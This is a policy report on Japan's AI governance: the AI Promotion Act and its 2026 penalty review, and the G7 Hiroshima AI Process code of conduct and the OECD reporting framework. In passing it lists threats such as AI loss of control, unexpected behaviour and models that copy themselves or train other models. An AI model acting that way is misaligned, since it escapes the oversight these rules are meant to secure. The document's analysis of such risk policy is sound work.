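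The AI Promotion Act followed, taking partial effect on 4 June 2025 and full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. The Act sets up a headquarters of all ministers under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. Companies must cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the government can investigate harm to people's rights and give guidance and advice, but a company that ignores them faces no penalty.

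Keita Nakayama of Waseda University criticised the Act in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025). He argued that companies couldn't tell where legality ended, and that this uncertainty might discourage innovation. The study group had feared instead that new rules would make Japanese companies hesitate needlessly, because they take compliance so seriously. Both fears are plausible, since a cautious company may hesitate over a vague duty as well as a strict one. Nakayama also found it unclear whether the researcher, the company or the owner would be liable if an AI product injured someone. He accepts, however, that discussion of liability is advancing separately for self-driving cars and medical AI, which is how the rule of using existing law first is meant to work. He also sees value in the Act as a legal basis for official action.

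### The review of 2026

In her speech of 10 July 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi also announced a review of the Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. She promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, a public body that works on safety testing. The Prime Minister's Office's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026) records that on 22 October her chief cabinet secretary told the responsible minister to proceed with both.

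A Cabinet Office working group started six days later and had an outline by 18 November, which 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) describes in detail. The group still considers it wrong to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and it leaves most risks to existing laws and guidelines. It makes an exception for AI capable enough to play a central part in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, or to cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Providers of such systems would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders.

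A company would be penalized for defying the government's demands, but not simply for neglecting safety. Foreign services would come under the law if enough people in Japan used them. The group hasn't set a performance threshold or the size of the penalties.

One reason for the change is that some companies, which the working group didn't name, had refused to cooperate when officials tried to use Article 16. This is a clear gap by the study group's test, since voluntary effort had failed. The government was lucky to discover it through unanswered questions rather than an accident.

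The companies consulted wanted different rules. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google asked the government not to impose duties before release and to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, feared that the rules would burden only domestic companies if they didn't cover services from abroad.

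On 27 November a government panel presented the outline of a bill with these duties and penalties. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reported that the government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), citing the news agency Kyodo, listed loss of control among the threats that prompted the bill.

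The government has also returned to the question of liability. On 24 November another panel began to consider who is responsible for contracts made by AI agents, for example when an agent places an order that exceeds its user's budget. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026), the panel planned to settle its basic approach to regulation by the end of the year.

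## How the Summary was used in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

Japan also tried to shape AI rules abroad through the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI that the G7 countries began in 2023 under its presidency. The G7's leaders launched the talks six days before the AI Strategic Council finished the Summary, but Japan gave the other governments a digest of it at the first working meeting. Japan also consulted the Council several times before the G7 agreed on a code of conduct that October.

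### The G7's plans before the Summary

The idea for the Hiroshima AI Process came from the G7's digital ministers, who met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023. They planned a forum on generative AI that would likely cover governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They wanted to draw on the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). JIPDEC's *AIに関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成AIのインパクト* (2023), an overview by a Japanese digital-policy foundation, adds that the ministers adopted an action plan for making national AI rules "interoperable".

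The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima three weeks later and told their ministers to set up a working group and hold the discussions by the end of the year. Their list of possible topics, as quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, is almost the same as the ministers' list. The Council's members also knew the ministers' list, because the Cabinet Office's slides for their first meeting, on 11 May, summarized what the ministers had agreed.

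### What the members wanted from international rules

The Tentative Summary argued that AI crosses borders too easily for one country to manage its risks alone. Its full text called for Japan's rules to fit the broad principles that other countries share, and for officials to compare national rules in detail and keep them interoperable. Interoperable rules don't have to be identical. A developer might, for example, use one safety assessment to satisfy officials in both Tokyo and Brussels. The idea suited Japan, which relied on guidelines while the EU was writing a detailed statute, but it was still vague. In August, a member told the AI Strategic Council that research was needed on what interoperability meant in the Hiroshima AI Process.

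"Responsible deployment" is even vaguer. The members wrote the phrase in English in their Japanese text and noted that the concept was spreading, but didn't define it.

The members also wanted Japan to lead the debate. They reasoned that because Japan has many natural disasters, it might have useful knowledge about AI in disaster relief and about what to do when an AI system that many people rely on breaks down. This argument is specific and sensible. They also expected Japan's researchers to contribute because they considered them fair, neutral and highly ethical, which is a less convincing argument. Japan's best claim to leadership in 2023 was that it held the G7 presidency and could write the first drafts.

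### The digest and the questionnaire

Communications minister Takeaki Matsumoto told the AI Strategic Council on 26 May that the working group would meet for the first time on 30 May. A month later he reported back. According to the minutes of 26 June, Japan had given the digest to the other G7 members at the meeting so that it could serve as a base for their discussions. Japan had then sent them a questionnaire to take stock of each government's views on generative AI. (JIPDEC dates the first meeting to 31 May.)

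This is the best evidence that the Summary reached the G7, but the other governments received only the digest, with its bare list of risks. Although the digest could have helped them choose subjects, it contained very little they could copy into a rule.

The OECD compiled the answers over the summer. According to JIPDEC, every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner listed these risks in the same order, followed by exaggerated bias and discrimination. The opportunities included higher productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the results as a "snapshot in time" from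 the first half of 2023.

The Summary includes all three leading risks but has only one sentence on bias, which the commissioner placed fourth. In September, when the ministers picked out the report's main areas of concern, they didn't mention unemployment.

### From Japan's proposal to the code of conduct

The Council discussed Japan's own answers to the questionnaire on 26 June, but the government has published neither the draft answers nor the members' comments on them. On 4 August, officials showed the members an outline of the interim results that Japan hoped to get from the G7. The government has not published that outline or the members' comments on it either. Hideki Murai, the prime minister's adviser, said the government would use the comments to write a Japanese proposal, but warned that the negotiations might require some flexibility.

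The ministers met by video on 7 September and adopted the G7's *Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement* (2023). It contains ten draft principles for developers of advanced AI and a plan to turn them into a code of conduct. According to the AI Strategic Council's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), Murai told the council's members the next day that the G7 had agreed on the outline based on the Japanese proposal they had discussed. The members were pleased, and one of them, evidently the cloud executive Kunihiro Tanaka, was glad that the text included the involvement of companies and civil society, which he had been urging on the government.

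Two passages in the ministers' statement resemble the Summary. The ministers wrote that AI needs "appropriate guardrails", and they let each country apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments or a mixture, much as the Council had declined to choose between hard and soft law. Neither resemblance is strong evidence that the ministers drew on the Summary, because "guardrails" is a common word in discussions of AI, and governments with such different legal plans would probably have insisted on some freedom anyway.

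In October, Kishida and a new communications minister, Junji Suzuki, presented the work to governments and companies from outside the G7 at an internet governance conference in Kyoto. On 30 October, in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed the finished guiding principles and code of conduct.

### The Summary and the code compared

The guiding principles and the code each have eleven points. The principles give the aims, and the code describes what developers of advanced AI should do to achieve them. The communications ministry lists the code's points in its guide for companies, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026).

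| Subject in the Summary | Closest points in the code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish a model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses (3) | The Summary also wanted openness about training data and how models produce answers |
| Personal data | Protect personal data (11); disclose privacy policies (5) | Little |
| Crime | Reduce risks before release (1); deal with misuse after it (2) | The Summary relied first on criminal law |
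| Disinformation | Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made content (7) | The Summary also covered fake accounts and the manipulation of opinion |
| Cyberattacks | Physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders (6) | This point concerns the developer's own security; the Summary was also concerned with the public |
| Schools | None; education is one of the global problems AI should help to solve (9) | The Summary covered homework and creativity |
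| Copyright | Protect intellectual property (11) | The Summary left open when training harms rights holders unfairly |
| Unemployment | None | The Summary proposed research and retraining |

The two documents have different readers, which explains some of the gaps. The Council was mostly advising the Japanese government, which sets school policy and can pay for retraining. An AI developer can do neither, so there was little reason to cover these topics in a code for developers.

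The treatment of disinformation is harder to explain, since it was the one risk that every respondent had named. The AI Strategic Council's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records that on 7 November a member, evidently the disinformation researcher Shinichi Yamaguchi, said the guiding principles didn't mention the subject at all. He understood that the G7 was discussing it separately, but he saw little point in leaving it out and suggested adding support for technology to counter it. His complaint is slightly too strong, because watermarks would help people recognise fake pictures, though they would do little against many fake accounts posting plausible text.

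The ten draft principles of September did not include the eleventh point, on personal data and intellectual property. The ministers had promised to keep considering both subjects, and adding this point brought the final text closer to the Summary.

The G7 went further than the Summary in other places. Its code calls for developers to watch for problems after release, share information about incidents, and prioritize research on reducing risks. The Summary called for developers to assess their own risks, but its main text didn't mention testing before release. The questionnaire that the OECD later wrote for companies following the code covers testing.

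The questionnaire also covers dangers missing from the Summary. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) lists models that copy themselves or train other models, systems that interfere with critical infrastructure, and single events that set off a chain reaction. The Summary treated instructions for making weapons as a crime problem and left out loss of control, so the G7's work is much more useful than the Council's on the most severe risks.

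### How much the Council influenced the G7

Government representatives negotiated the G7 texts in a working group that Japan's communications ministry had set up with the Digital Agency and the economy ministry. The English digest may have encouraged an exaggerated view of the AI Strategic Council's part. In a note at the top, the Council says its members "compiled" the summary on the basis of recent technical changes and the Hiroshima AI Process. This means only that the members wrote their paper with the G7's plans in mind, but a hasty reader could conclude that the Council compiled the process itself.

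At the meeting on 7 November, Murai nevertheless credited the progress of the Hiroshima AI Process to the Council members' contributions, starting with the Summary. He was thanking them, so some generosity is to be expected. His account of the Japanese proposal is more specific and therefore more convincing. But both statements come from an official who led the government's side of the work, and in their September statement the ministers credited the OECD's report without mentioning the Summary.

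Similarities between the subjects of the Summary and the Hiroshima Process don't prove that the Summary had influence, because the G7 ministers had chosen their subjects in April, before it was published. An AI council at the think tank CSIS had also published proposals for the Hiroshima summit on 27 April (Karger, 2023, *CSIS AI Council White Paper on global AI Governance*). In June, the G7's privacy regulators declared that developers must obey existing law, which is close to the first rule of Japan's AI Strategy Council, the body that wrote the Summary.

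Voluntary commitments by AI companies are another serious candidate for the source of the code. Takaichi told the members on 4 August that the American government had asked the main AI companies in July for such commitments on safety, security and trust. A code of conduct for developers resembles company commitments more than it resembles a paper advising a government. The Japanese government could settle much of the question by publishing the August proposal so that others could compare it with the September text.

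On present evidence, the Summary probably mattered most as preparation. Four days before the first working meeting, it gave Japanese officials a position that eight experts had approved. The communications ministry also used it to explain the talks. The ministry's slides for a cloud-industry conference listed the seven risks as problems that existing AI principles couldn't fully handle, beside the subjects for new rules. The Council's advice in August is more likely to have affected the wording of the code, because by then the members were commenting on what Japan would propose.

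At least one member thought the Summary was no longer enough. At the November meeting, the last speaker, apparently Yutaka Matsuo, pointed to the new US executive order on AI and the British AI safety summit, and said Japan needed to publish something that went a step further.

### The reporting framework and the Friends Group

The G7 leaders had also asked for a wider policy framework by the end of 2023, and the digital ministers endorsed it on 1 December. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the framework as the first policy package of its kind that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on.

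Japan then looked for support outside the G7. Matsuo had said in his list of future tasks for the Council that it was important to spread the results to many more countries. He noted that poorer countries feared being left behind in AI development, and he wanted Japan to take a lead on governance, data and training, according to the AI Strategic Council. Japan set up a Friends Group for governments that support the process. The group had 55 members by October 2025, according to slides on the website of NMDA (2025), a Japanese foundation. There is also a Partners' Community for companies, international organisations and civil society.

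The code included no way to tell whether anyone followed it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to develop one, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The resulting reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. Companies answer 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD publishes their answers on its website. Arisa Ema, one of the Council's eight members, later co-wrote a handbook to help companies prepare their reports.

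Twenty organisations had reported by June 2025, but only 25 had by 1 May 2026. Of the 25, nine are Japanese and seven are American, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon. The list also includes a South Korean preparatory school. Meta is not on it. Persuading several of the leading developers to answer the same questions in public is an achievement for a voluntary scheme.

The answers are the companies' own accounts of what they do. The Council had suggested considering outside certification and audits, which would give readers more reason to trust such accounts. On 7 November 2023, a member, evidently the lawyer Atsushi Okada, had warned against expecting too much from such checks. He noted that companies with a Japanese privacy certificate had recently had incidents, and he doubted how far an audit could detect bias or keep up with a system that continues to learn.

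In the first reports, larger technology companies tend to have more advanced methods, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole, according to the OECD summary carried in Reuters' *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Use of watermarks and similar tools, the code's main measure against fake content, was still limited beyond some large firms.

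Smaller companies have had trouble with the code too. According to the communications ministry, a Canadian government toolkit identifies three things as particularly hard for them: assessing risks before use, monitoring problems afterwards and adopting technical standards. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework, which mixes multiple-choice questions with written answers so that more organisations can take part. By the launch, 57 organisations had said they would. The new format should make the reports easier to compare, though multiple-choice answers give less information than good written ones.
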